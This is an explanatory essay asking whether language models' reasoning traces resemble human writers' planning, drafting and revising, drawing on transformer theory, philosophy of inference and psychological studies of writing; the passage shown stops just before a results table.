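# Whether language models reason as human writers do when they draft and plan

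## The comparison between a model's reasoning and a writer's

A language model, the technology behind chatbots, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The leading models now write out their working, often at length, before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, a chain of thought or a scratchpad. It tends to look like the notes a person makes before writing an essay, with an outline, a trial argument and second thoughts. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how similar the two are, and their disagreement depends partly on how a model produces text.

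### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "To be or not to", for example, a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). The program that runs the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. The model's text is all produced this way, including both its reasoning trace and its answer.

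Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines, for every token, information from the tokens before it, so that the numbers standing for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" refers to. The stack has the same number of layers whatever the question, so a hard sum gets no more of them than an easy one. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that this partly explained why the models of the time could write simple programs but did badly at predicting what the same programs would output, which required doing the whole calculation in one pass.

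Later work made the limit more exact. Some calculations are serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before, and in a single forward pass the depth of the stack caps the number of serial steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, discuss problems that a standard transformer cannot solve at every input size if it must answer at once. One of them is deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. (The result depends on conjectures that are standard in complexity theory.)

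A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. Each token it produces becomes part of the input to every later pass, so it can use those results in later steps. Nye and colleagues trained models to do long addition this way. For 29 + 57, the model wrote one line for the units (9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1) and one for the tens (2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0), then the answer, 86. The training problems used numbers of up to eight digits. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, models trained without the written steps failed completely, while among models trained with them, larger ones did better.

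*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, in general, a transformer can carry out on the order of T serial steps with T intermediate tokens. How much this helps depends on how T grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal found that a logarithmic number of tokens adds little. A number proportional to the input length lets a transformer simulate any finite-state machine, a simple device that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state. With a polynomial number, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. These results assume idealised transformers with ideally chosen weights. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe relating such results to the behaviour of real trained models as a central challenge.

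Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a formula. If Sₖ is the text after k cycles and M is the model, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ means that the new token joins the end of the text. Apart from the weights, which training has fixed, nothing else carries over from one cycle to the next. Software does store some results of earlier passes to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text.

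One analogy for a model's reasoning is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was on entering, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person can still solve a long problem this way by leaving results on the board. But the board would not show the mental arithmetic done in between, and the person might use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread. Someone using an ordinary notebook, by contrast, also remembers things that aren't written in it. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers some experimental support for the view of tokens as memory. On two synthetic tasks, the written tokens stored intermediate values much as variables do in a program. The experiments used a single small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, so they are suggestive at most for larger ones.

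### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Nye and colleagues mostly trained their models to write out steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect from the prompt alone. They put eight worked examples before a new question, and the model wrote out steps for that question too. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a standard set of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models in the study.

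In 2024 reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that rewarded outputs become more likely, began to replace prompting as the way to get models to reason step by step. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which was trained this way to use its chain of thought. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described the new models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompt that people had used since 2022. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. Models trained this way are now called reasoning models, and Millière and Buckner report that the most advanced language models of 2026 undergo this kind of training.

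*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such training run in detail. The run started from a base model, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model produced 16 responses. Automatic checks rewarded a response for a correct final answer and for putting the working between the right markers, and training favoured the responses that scored above their group's average. The reward did not depend on whether the steps in between were sound. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens and began to include checks and alternative approaches. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model went back over its work.

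This first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace, and its writing ability was limited. To make the final R1, DeepSeek-AI added thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. For general requests, which have no answer that a program can check, a second network scored the responses, and the score for helpfulness depended only on the final answer. Essay writing differs from the problems used to make the traces long and elaborate, because those problems had checkable answers and most essays do not. OpenAI, too, found that people preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural language tasks.

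A reasoning trace is ordinary text, despite the training behind it. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* illustrates this with GPT-OSS, an open-weight model whose output uses special tokens to separate the trace from the answer. A parser then sends the two to different places. Companies with closed models usually hide the raw trace. OpenAI, for example, showed o1 users a model-written summary instead.

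### Three claims in one analogy

The analogy with writing is that the trace is to the answer as a writer's notes and drafts are to the essay. It bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately, and an invented example helps to pull them apart. Suppose someone asks a model whether a town should close its main street to cars, and the model writes the following made-up trace:

- Claim: yes, close the street.
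- First reason: people on foot spend more in the shops than people driving through.
- Second reason: most of the town's accidents involving pedestrians happen there.
- Objection: the shops need deliveries.
- Reply: let vans in before ten in the morning.

The model then answers with a short essay that recommends closing the street to everything except early deliveries.

**Models perform the same activities as writers.** This claim says that models plan, draft and revise. The list would be a plan that guides the essay, and the rule about vans would be a revision, since the position at the end is narrower than the one at the start. The claim would fail for this trace if the last two lines were there only because opinion pieces usually have an objection and a reply at that point, and the model was never reviewing its position. The claim also depends on what writers do, which psychologists have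 studied in some detail.

**A model may not use its written reasoning as a writer uses notes.** A writer draws on notes when writing an essay. The loop described above lets a model use its trace in the same way, but does not guarantee that it will. One could test this by deleting the line about vans and letting the model continue. If the exemption for deliveries then disappeared from the essay, the line had contributed to it. If the exemption still appeared, the model could evidently arrive at it without the note. Millière and Buckner argue that when a person writes out a proof, each written step is a key part of the input to the next, but that this is not necessarily so for reasoning models.

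Words can also be useful to a model for reasons other than what they mean to a reader. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number is computed from the earlier ones. A program could add ten to every number before writing it down, then subtract ten before using it. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Every number it writes would be wrong, but the program would still need the earlier ones to get the right answer. In principle, the line about vans could also affect the essay for reasons unrelated to vans.

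**The steps between the words are inferences.** To infer is, roughly, to reach a conclusion because the premises support it, although philosophers dispute what this requires. In the example, the model would have to recommend closure because the points about shopping and accidents support it, and treat the early-morning rule as answering the objection because vans can still deliver before ten. If the question had said that all the accidents happen at a junction on the edge of town, a model that was drawing inferences should drop accidents as a reason, and perhaps recommend closure less firmly, while a model that was only continuing the text as similar texts continue might keep it. Having a scratchpad does not settle whether a model is drawing inferences. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory that does not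 itself constrain or validate the move from one state to the next.

One of these claims can hold when another does not. A model might keep a running total in its trace by following a memorised recipe, so that the words store intermediate results as a writer's notes would, though it is doubtful whether any step is an inference. It might reach a conclusion within a forward pass and write the justification afterwards, in which case the written reasoning contributed nothing to the conclusion. Or it might have a plan for the essay in its internal state and never write an outline.

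### Why fluent text settles none of them

If a person had written the five lines about the main street, most readers would readily grant all three claims. The same lines from a language model are much weaker evidence for those claims. Training on human text makes a model better at producing what people would write, and people have written many opinion pieces with a claim, two reasons, an objection and a reply. A model that could only imitate this form would therefore produce much the same list.

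There is also direct evidence that models can write fluently without reasoning soundly. Wei and colleagues found that prompting for written steps helped only models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Smaller models wrote chains that were "fluent but illogical", and they scored lower than when they answered directly. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that on certain synthetic tasks, meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, can improve performance as much as written-out reasoning does.

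How human a trace sounds may also have little to do with how well it works. DeepSeek-AI rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance, and kept the reward because people prefer readable text. Levy and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something other than reconsideration. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) compares traces to what a tutor might say while helping a student, and warns that they do not always match the model's computation.

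Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that researchers should stop calling these tokens "reasoning traces" or "thinking traces", because the names imply that the steps resemble human ones and reveal the model's thinking. This is a good argument against taking a trace at face value, but it does not show that any of the three claims is false. The remark that a language model only predicts the next token does not show this either. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does, and it leaves out the training that comes after pretraining. One way to predict the next line of an argument well is to work out what follows from the lines before it. To find out whether a model does this, researchers would have to change the accident figures or delete the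 line about vans and see what happens to the essay, or examine the network's internal states while it writes.

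## What separates inference from pattern completion

Engineers use the word "inference" for any run of a trained language model, even one that produces nonsense. Philosophers use it more narrowly. On the rough definition given earlier, to infer is to reach a conclusion because the premises support it. Pattern completion means continuing a text the way similar texts continue, and it can lead to the same conclusion whether or not the premises support it. Much of the dispute about models is over whether they reach conclusions because the premises support them.

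### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The logician Gottlob Frege described inferring as making a judgment "because we are cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris discusses this definition and a later version by the philosopher Paul Boghossian. Frege's definition covers only inferences from true premises that justify the conclusion, but people also infer from false premises and draw conclusions that don't follow. Boghossian therefore requires only that the reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason. He calls this the taking condition.

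Suppose a councillor believes that vans can deliver before ten, and that if they can, the shops will have their stock. She concludes that the shops will have their stock. She meets the taking condition if she takes these beliefs to support the conclusion and accepts it for that reason. She does not meet it if a shopkeeper had already persuaded her of the conclusion and the two beliefs merely passed through her mind before the conclusion did.

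The condition excludes many human mental processes. For example, people judge each other's emotions from small cues in the face, usually without knowing which cues. Valaris does not count these judgments as inferences, though some psychologists call them unconscious inferences. Misreading a face is rather like experiencing a visual illusion, whereas someone who draws a bad conclusion from evidence may have been hasty or biased, and other people can fairly criticise them for it. On this view, inference is something a person does and is responsible for.

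A reliable link between evidence and conclusion is also not enough for good reasoning. In one of Valaris's examples, Tom believes that certain spots on the face are a demon's mark and that people with the mark soon die. He sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are actually a sign of advanced disease, so they support the conclusion, but Tom has no justification for taking them to support it.

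It is hard to say what taking consists in. The obvious answer is that it is one more belief, namely that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why this cannot be enough, in a short dialogue called "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts two statements:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

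The Tortoise does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, pointing out that someone could accept A, B and C without seeing that Z must be true if they are. So Achilles adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and months later he is still writing more such statements in his notebook.

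Every statement Achilles adds is true, but none gets the Tortoise to accept Z. At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to conclusion without consulting another premise. If a model's reasoning trace contains the line "so these two reasons support closing the street", the model has added a statement like C. Whether the line is part of an inference depends on how the model gets from there to its conclusion.

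Valaris finds a similar problem in the common view that people reason by following rules. Under one such rule, anyone who may rationally believe p and "if p then q" may also believe q. To apply it, the councillor would have to note that she may believe her two premises, then conclude from the rule that she may believe the shops will have their stock. But that step has the same form as the one the rule was supposed to explain. Boghossian responds by treating rule-following as a basic ability that nobody can analyse further. Valaris prefers to drop the rules. On this account, understanding a statement means knowing which possible situations would make it true, and reasoning means ruling out some of the possible situations. The councillor reasons about vans and shops without thinking about her own beliefs.

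### A rule built into the system

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum ask for less than Boghossian does. As Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think*, the two philosophers hold that a system passes from one mental state to another by inference when three conditions hold:

- Both states are discursive, which means that they have parts arranged in a structure, as a sentence does.
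- The system's architecture contains a rule, and the two states fit the rule because of their structure.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

For the councillor, the rule would be "from p and 'if p then q', go to q". She need not believe the rule or be able to state it. It acts on her premises and is not itself a premise, so Carroll's regress never starts. The rule works the same way whatever p and q are about.

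A built-in rule, unlike a regular habit, is one that would describe every step of the relevant kind if the system made no performance errors. A system can therefore have a rule and often break it, or behave in line with a rule it does not have. A system with a fallacious rule built in, such as one that goes from q and "if p then q" to p, would still be inferring, only badly. The taking condition also allows for bad inference, because people can mistakenly take premises to support a conclusion. Gottlieb and colleagues use this point against Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that models do not think because a thinker would have to be mostly rational. A model's mistakes do not by themselves show that it isn't inferring.

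Cameron Buckner defines inference even more broadly, partly so that animals can count as making inferences. He treats it as a refined form of association that does not require logical rules or sentence-like thoughts. For example, lions don't usually hunt giraffes, which can kill with a kick, but one group learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who recognises the situation and attacks has made an inference in Buckner's sense.

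### The argument against models, premise by premise

The case that language models do not infer can be put like this:

1. To infer a conclusion, one must take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason.
2. A language model selects each token by learned association.
3. Selecting a token by learned association is not taking premises to support a conclusion.
4. Therefore, language models do not infer.

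The first premise is Boghossian's. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues for something close to the other two but doesn't discuss the taking condition. It is mainly about abduction, which is inference from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained.

Floridi and colleagues imagine asking a model why a car won't start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil and adds that the battery is the likelier cause, much as a mechanic would. They hold that the model is reproducing the form of many explanations in its training data, including the habit of ending with the likeliest one. They also contrast a person who sees smoke and infers that there is a fire in the world with a model that receives the word "smoke" and predicts the word "fire". They grant that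 a model's associations contain much common sense about causes, but deny that the model understands its explanations or can check whether they are true. They think the same is true when a model uses a hidden scratchpad, since it produces that token by token as well.

Anyone who prefers one of the less demanding accounts of inference can reject the first premise. Even those who accept the taking condition may find it hard to apply to models. Boghossian denies that taking requires thoughts about one's own thoughts, which makes it easier to believe that people meet the condition all the time. His denial also makes it less clear what a model would have to lack to fail the condition.

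The second premise is true if it means only that the model learned its probabilities from regularities in data. It is a much stronger claim if it means that the model contains only links between words that tend to occur together. Treating the training objective as proof of the stronger claim would be the redescription fallacy described earlier. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =" is a problem in arithmetic, and after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" it is a problem in logic. The objective doesn't prevent a model from learning logic from such examples, though a model might still fail to do so.

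Grzankowski and colleagues add that two descriptions of a system can both be true. An account of someone's neurons does not usually rule out an account of their reasons, and a sceptic who thinks that "it's only predicting tokens" rules out reasoning should explain why models are different. Describing a model as a token predictor also gives very little basis for predicting what it can do. The description fits a model that solves every logic problem and a model that solves none equally well, so no one can use it to distinguish them.

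Floridi and colleagues offer some evidence about trained models, mainly that small changes to a problem can make them fail. Their own sample dialogues illustrate how a sceptic would interpret an answer more than how a model arrived at it. They also write that successive GPT models have gained nothing extraordinary apart from scale and broader training data. This is hard to reconcile with the use of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers even when they don't resemble anything a person wrote.

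What transformers can learn is partly an empirical question. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers do not bind variables, meaning that they do not treat a symbol as a placeholder that can take different values. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues that points the other way. The researchers trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable could take its value from another, so the model had to follow a chain of assignments to find a value. Early in training, the model relied on shortcuts tied to particular content. Later it developed a general mechanism that followed the chain whatever the variables and values were, and the researchers intervened in the network to show how this worked. This mechanism is close to a built-in rule, although it is unclear whether the states involved are discursive. The network was also trained only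 on this task, so the experiment shows that the architecture allows such a mechanism, but not that a chatbot uses one when it writes about a town's main street.

The third premise is plausible if an association is a direct link by which one idea calls up another, as "Paris" may call up "France". But the evidence for the second premise supports only a looser meaning, in which anything learned from statistical regularities is an association. A general mechanism for following assignments would be an association only in the looser sense. The argument requires "association" to mean the same thing in both premises, so a sceptic would have to show that every step inside a trained model is a direct link.

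### Thinking by association alone

Gottlieb and colleagues try to show, without examining a network's internals, that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They call this a-thinking, and it is neither rational nor irrational. They contrast it with i-thinking, which moves by inference and which people can assess as rational or irrational.

They distinguish inference from association by asking what can change a step in thought. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel queasy at the smell of it even after learning that poison on the fish was the cause. Knowing this doesn't break the association, but extinction and counterconditioning can. In extinction, a person or animal repeatedly encounters one thing without the other. Counterconditioning gives the association the opposite value, pleasant instead of unpleasant or the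 reverse. Unlike an association, an inference can also change in response to a reason.

Gottlieb and colleagues then consider how people change what models do. A model trained only on the text "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would stop predicting "furiously" after "sleep" if it were trained further on Wikipedia, where that word rarely follows "sleep". They count this as extinction. Training on human ratings can stop a model from telling users that they have asked a stupid question, which they count as counterconditioning. Developers can also raise the temperature setting, which makes the choice of token more random but does not act on any particular step in thought.

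A model that has called Baltimore the capital of Texas may drop the claim when a user points out that Baltimore isn't in Texas. This looks very much like responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a thinker can respond to a reason only if the thinker believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, and a conversation does not change the weights.

I̶n̶ ̶this reply, the requirement of a lasting belief is doubtful.

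## How human writers plan, draft and revise

Whether models plan, draft and revise as human writers do depends on how those writers work. Psychologists who have studied people as they write describe a less orderly process than the sequence of outline, draft and corrections that schools often teach, and they disagree about where in the process new ideas come from.

### Writers thinking aloud

In the 1970s the rhetoric scholar Linda Flower and the psychologist John Hayes began asking people to say whatever they were thinking as they wrote. They recorded and transcribed the speech, then searched each transcript for signs of what the writer was doing at each point. Psychologists call such a transcript a think-aloud protocol.

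The model that Flower and Hayes drew from these protocols, best known from their 1981 paper, has three main processes. Planning means coming up with content, organising it and setting goals. Translating means turning ideas into sentences. Reviewing means reading the text so far and changing it. All three draw on the writer's long-term memory and the existing text, and a monitor controls the switching between them.

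Hayes and Flower (1980), in *Writing as Problem Solving*, report that some of these processes can interrupt others, so they are not stages completed in order. Suppose a resident is writing to the local newspaper in favour of closing the main street to cars. Halfway through a sentence about the shops, she rereads it, notices that it is true of the cafés but not of the furniture shop, and stops to look for a better reason. She has gone from translating to reviewing to planning within one sentence. She could not have done all her planning beforehand, because she saw the problem only after she had started writing the sentence. The processes can also contain one another. To repair a weak paragraph while reviewing, she may have to plan, write and review a new one.

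Hayes and Flower also observed that writing may change a writer's goals. The resident might set out to persuade her neighbours and end up advising the council on how to arrange deliveries. The 1980 model did not include this, but Flower and Hayes made it one of the main claims of the 1981 version.

Writers who think aloud can't report how they form a sentence, because they are mostly unaware of it, and people's accounts of their own reasoning are sometimes wrong. Talking while writing may also disrupt the writing or make it more deliberate than usual. Hayes later revised the model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*. He removed the monitor, stopped treating planning and reviewing as separate basic processes, and added motivation and transcription, the physical work of getting words onto the page. The three original terms are still useful names for things writers do, but they may not correspond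 to separate parts of the mind.

### Telling what one knows and changing it

Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, two educational psychologists, described beginners' writing as knowledge telling and experienced writers' as knowledge transforming.

In knowledge telling, the writer thinks of something relevant, writes it down, then thinks of the next thing. The ideas appear in the order they came to mind, and any revision is cosmetic, though the result can be perfectly readable. Flower and Hayes said of children's writing that "if you can think it, it goes in the paper". A knowledge-teller writing about the main street might write that cars are noisy, that people on foot spend more in the shops and that there have been accidents, and stop when nothing else comes to mind.

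In knowledge transforming, the writer also has to solve problems about the text, such as what a sceptical reader would accept, and solving them can change what the writer believes about the subject. If the resident tries to answer a shopkeeper who needs deliveries, she may realise that she objects to through traffic rather than to vans. Her letter then argues for something different from what she believed when she started writing. Scardamalia, Bereiter and Steinbach called this the "joint evolution of the composition and the writer's understanding".

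Expert writers often make an assignment harder for themselves by adding requirements that novices do not consider. They also plan and revise more. But Baaijen and Galbraith (2018) point out in *Discovery Through Writing* that earlier researchers had mostly assumed, without testing it, that this extra work improves the writer's understanding as well as the text.

### Outlines and rough drafts

Ronald Kellogg tested two common pieces of writing advice, to make an outline and to begin with a rough draft. Both might help because planning, translating ideas into text, and reviewing all compete for the writer's limited attention, and a writer who does fewer of these at once might do each better.

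Kellogg (1987), in *Writing Performance*, had college students write letters with or without a written outline, and with either a rough or a polished first draft. The outline improved the letters but didn't make the students more efficient overall. Writing a rough draft changed when they reviewed their work but had no effect on quality or efficiency. Kellogg also surveyed science and engineering faculty and found that those who used written outlines more often tended to be more productive. This is consistent with the experiment, though a survey can't show that the outlines were the cause.

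To find out how outlines help, Kellogg used a method that measures what writers are doing without making them talk throughout. *Effects of planning strategies on writing dynamics and final texts*, by Limpo and Alves, describes the method and uses a later version of it. While composing, the writer hears tones at random intervals, responds to each as quickly as possible, and then reports whether the tone interrupted planning, translating or reviewing. Researchers use the reports to estimate how the writer's time is divided. They estimate mental effort from how much slower the writer responds than when not writing. In many such studies, translating takes 40 to 50 per cent of the writing time. The method slows writers down but does not seem to change their texts much.

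In *Attentional Overload And Writing Performance*, Kellogg (1988) again found that a written outline improved quality and a rough draft did not. In a second experiment, a mental outline worked as well as a written one, so Kellogg concluded that the written outline didn't help by serving as an external memory aid. Both kinds of outline let writers spend more of their time translating ideas into text, but neither reduced the effort this took.

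Unwritten outlines complicate the comparison between a model's reasoning trace and a writer's notes. A person can make an outline, write none of it down and still benefit from it for the rest of the essay. A model carries forward only its text, so it can't keep a private outline in quite this way, though it might work out the same plan again at each pass.

Limpo and Alves tested outlining with 63 undergraduates, who wrote argumentative essays. One group filled in an outline with places for arguments, counter-arguments and rebuttals, a second listed ideas, and a third did an unrelated task before writing. Mean quality scores, adjusted for text length and response speed, were 4.57 for the outline group, 3.83 for the list group and 3.79 for the group that did not plan. Listing ideas was therefore hardly better than not planning. The outline group's essays were also more persuasive and contained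 more elements of an argument.

Kellogg's explanation had less support in this study. The outline group did concentrate more on translating early on, but Limpo and Alves found no evidence that this explained why their essays were better. Organising the ideas in advance may have helped directly. The outline that Limpo and Alves supplied had much the same parts as the made-up trace about the main street, including reasons, an objection and a reply. A conventional form can evidently help people write a better argument whether or not they change their minds while filling it in.

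### Discovery through writing

David Galbraith studies whether people come to understand a subject better by writing about it. One view, which Baaijen and Galbraith call the problem-solving account, derives from Flower and Hayes and from Bereiter and Scardamalia. It holds that writers make discoveries by deliberately fitting their ideas to the needs of the text, so good writing and better understanding should go together. Galbraith accepts that this deliberate work matters but thinks writers also form new ideas while producing sentences spontaneously. In *The Work of Writing*, Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) argue that writers put the content of a text together as they write, rather than retrieving it ready-made from memory.

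Galbraith's earlier experiments compared high self-monitors, who adapt what they say to their audience, with low self-monitors, who tend to say what they think regardless. High self-monitors produced more new ideas when making notes for an essay than when writing full text, while low self-monitors produced more when writing full text. The two groups reported similar changes in understanding. Galbraith inferred that there are two routes to discovery, one through deliberate planning and one through writing sentences.

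Baaijen and Galbraith tested this with 84 Dutch university students, half high self-monitors and half low, and analysed the results of 78. The students first had ten minutes to list ideas on whether "our growing dependence on computers and the Internet" was a good development. The researchers took the lists away and randomly assigned each student to spend five minutes either making a structured outline or writing one sentence that summed up their opinion. Everyone then had thirty minutes to write an article for the university newspaper. Immediately before and after writing it, they rated how much they felt they knew about the topic, from 1 to 7. Two writing tutors scored the articles from 1 to 9.

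A program recorded every keystroke. Such logs don't interrupt the writer, and they contain details of sentence production that writers can't report. The program's record breaks the writing into bursts, which are stretches of rapid typing. A burst may end in a pause of at least two seconds, or it may end when the writer goes back to change what they have just typed. From these and other details, Baaijen and Galbraith built two measures:

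- **Sentence production** ran from controlled to spontaneous. Controlled writers paused for longer before a sentence and then wrote it cleanly. Spontaneous writers paused briefly, wrote in short bursts and revised as they went.
- **Global linearity** was high when students wrote the text more or less from beginning to end. It was low when they kept going back to earlier parts, inserted new material or wrote sentences out of their final order.

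Students who wrote less linearly tended to report a greater gain in understanding, though the correlation was weak (−0.24 between linearity and gain). Both accounts predict this, but they disagree about sentences, and the results on that point favoured Galbraith. Among students who had begun with a single sentence of opinion, those who wrote more spontaneously gained more. Among those who had made an outline, gains were generally small, and spontaneous writing was associated with a fall in understanding.

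Better articles did not generally go with greater gains in understanding. Among students who had no outline and revised the structure of their text as they wrote, those who controlled their sentences carefully produced the best articles, but a different way of writing went with discovery. Baaijen and Galbraith conclude that the two aims conflict, because a writer can't follow a thought wherever it leads and make it clear to a reader at the same time. As a compromise, they suggest that the writer settle on an overall goal, draft freely and then impose a structure. Kellogg found no benefit from rough drafts, but he measured the quality of the text, not the writer's understanding.

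These results need some caution. The researchers assigned the type of planning but not the style of sentence production, so students whose understanding was already growing may have written more freely for that reason. The keystrokes show when students paused and what they changed, but not what they were thinking. The measure of understanding was a single rating of how much students felt they knew. In some earlier experiments, similar ratings correlated strongly, at about 0.7, with the number of new ideas people produced after writing, but a higher rating does not show that anyone reached a new conclusion, let alone a correct one. Baaijen, Galbraith and de Glopper (2014) found that the benefits of outlining also depended partly on what students believed writing was for.

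Galbraith's theory is also relevant to the argument that models only associate. It borrows from connectionism, the study of networks of simple connected units, and today's language models are networks of this kind. On this theory, a writer's knowledge of a topic lies in the strengths of many connections rather than in a store of separate ideas. Each burst of text is the network's response to the previous one, and an idea takes shape over several bursts. If this is roughly right, producing text piece by piece from learned connections does not distinguish a model from a person who is discovering something by writing. On the same theory, writers can also evaluate and reorganise the ideas they have produced.

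### Whether writers think in words

A reasoning trace consists of words, so the comparison with writers depends partly on whether people also reason in words. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* contrasts the view that language is at least partly the medium of thought with the view that it only conveys thoughts people already have in some other form.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, defend the second view. They argue that the language network, a set of brain areas that supports understanding and producing language, is largely separate from the systems people use to reason. Their main evidence is a double dissociation, meaning that either ability can fail while the other survives. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can still reason and solve problems,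 while some people with good language have serious difficulty thinking. Fedorenko told MIT News that when researchers measure the language mechanisms directly, they find that thinking does not really engage them. She and her colleagues add that languages have features that help a message survive noise or a listener's lapse of attention, and that these features would be pointless if language were mainly for private thought.

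Other studies of aphasia are less clear. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports results from a card-sorting task in which patients have to work out the rules for themselves. Seventy per cent of the patients managed at least two of the six categories, but none of those with a severe loss of comprehension did. Patients whose main difficulty was with grammar often did well. This suggests that reasoning can survive the loss of grammar but may depend on understanding what words mean. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review, describes related findings and the suggestion that people solve even non-verbal problems partly by talking to themselves silently. Another possible explanation is that a stroke severe enough to destroy comprehension also damages nearby areas needed for reasoning. Even a few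 patients who reason well without language would show that reasoning does not always require it.

Researchers also disagree about which brain areas support reasoning. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* describes several proposals, one of which links arguments such as "All As are Bs, all Bs are Cs, therefore all As are Cs" to the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region long associated with language. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, counters that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. This argument rests on linguistic theory and aesthetics, so it doesn't account for the patients who can reason without language.

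Even if Fedorenko and colleagues are right about the brain, writers may still use words to work out an argument. Many people can multiply in their heads but still use paper for a long multiplication. The resident may have understood the point about deliveries without words, but she noticed it because she was reading a sentence she had written. The evidence does suggest that a person's notes are a partial record of thinking that took some other form. In this respect, writers differ less from models than it may seem, since the calculations inside a forward pass are not in words either.

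### What to look for in a model

The research on writers suggests looking, among other things, for a change of goal in a model's trace and essay. A model that set out to argue for closing the street might find the case weak and decide to compare two traffic schemes instead. The rest of the essay should then follow the new aim, because announcing a change of plan would not be enough.

Writers also revise the argument, as well as wording such as "dangerous", which they might replace with "hazardous". For example, a writer might drop the accidents as a reason because they all happened at a junction elsewhere, and would then have to reconsider any later paragraph that relied on them.

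The third is a conclusion that the writer did not hold at the start. This is the hardest to establish, even for people, as the reliance on before-and-after ratings shows. A researcher could ask a model for its position many times before it does any reasoning, then check whether its position afterwards is different. Chance or the way the question was asked could still explain a difference, so the researcher would also need to find what in the reasoning had changed the answer.

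Plenty of human writing has none of these features. Novices tend to write down what they know in the order it occurs to them, and someone with a deadline may do the same. The undergraduates in Limpo and Alves's experiment began their essays about 4.6 seconds after the instructions ended, including those who had not been asked to plan. A model whose essays lacked all three features might therefore still write much like a hurried student, though not like an expert who is working out what to think.

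## Models' reasoning traces beside people thinking aloud

When people think aloud, researchers can often tell that they are revising. A writer might notice that a sentence is untrue, for example, or drop a reason that no longer holds. Several groups have looked for the same signs in models' reasoning traces and found many more of them in tasks with checkable answers than in tasks without. This matters for the comparison with writers because most writing tasks don't have a checkable answer.

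### How much reasoning helps with writing

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that reason before answering with similar models that answer directly, on both writing tasks and mathematics problems. The writing tasks came from WritingBench, a set of more than 1,200 tasks ranging from fiction to legal documents, and HelloBench, which draws on real users' requests. The mathematics problems included the 2025 AIME exam. In each cell below, the first score is without reasoning and the second is with it.

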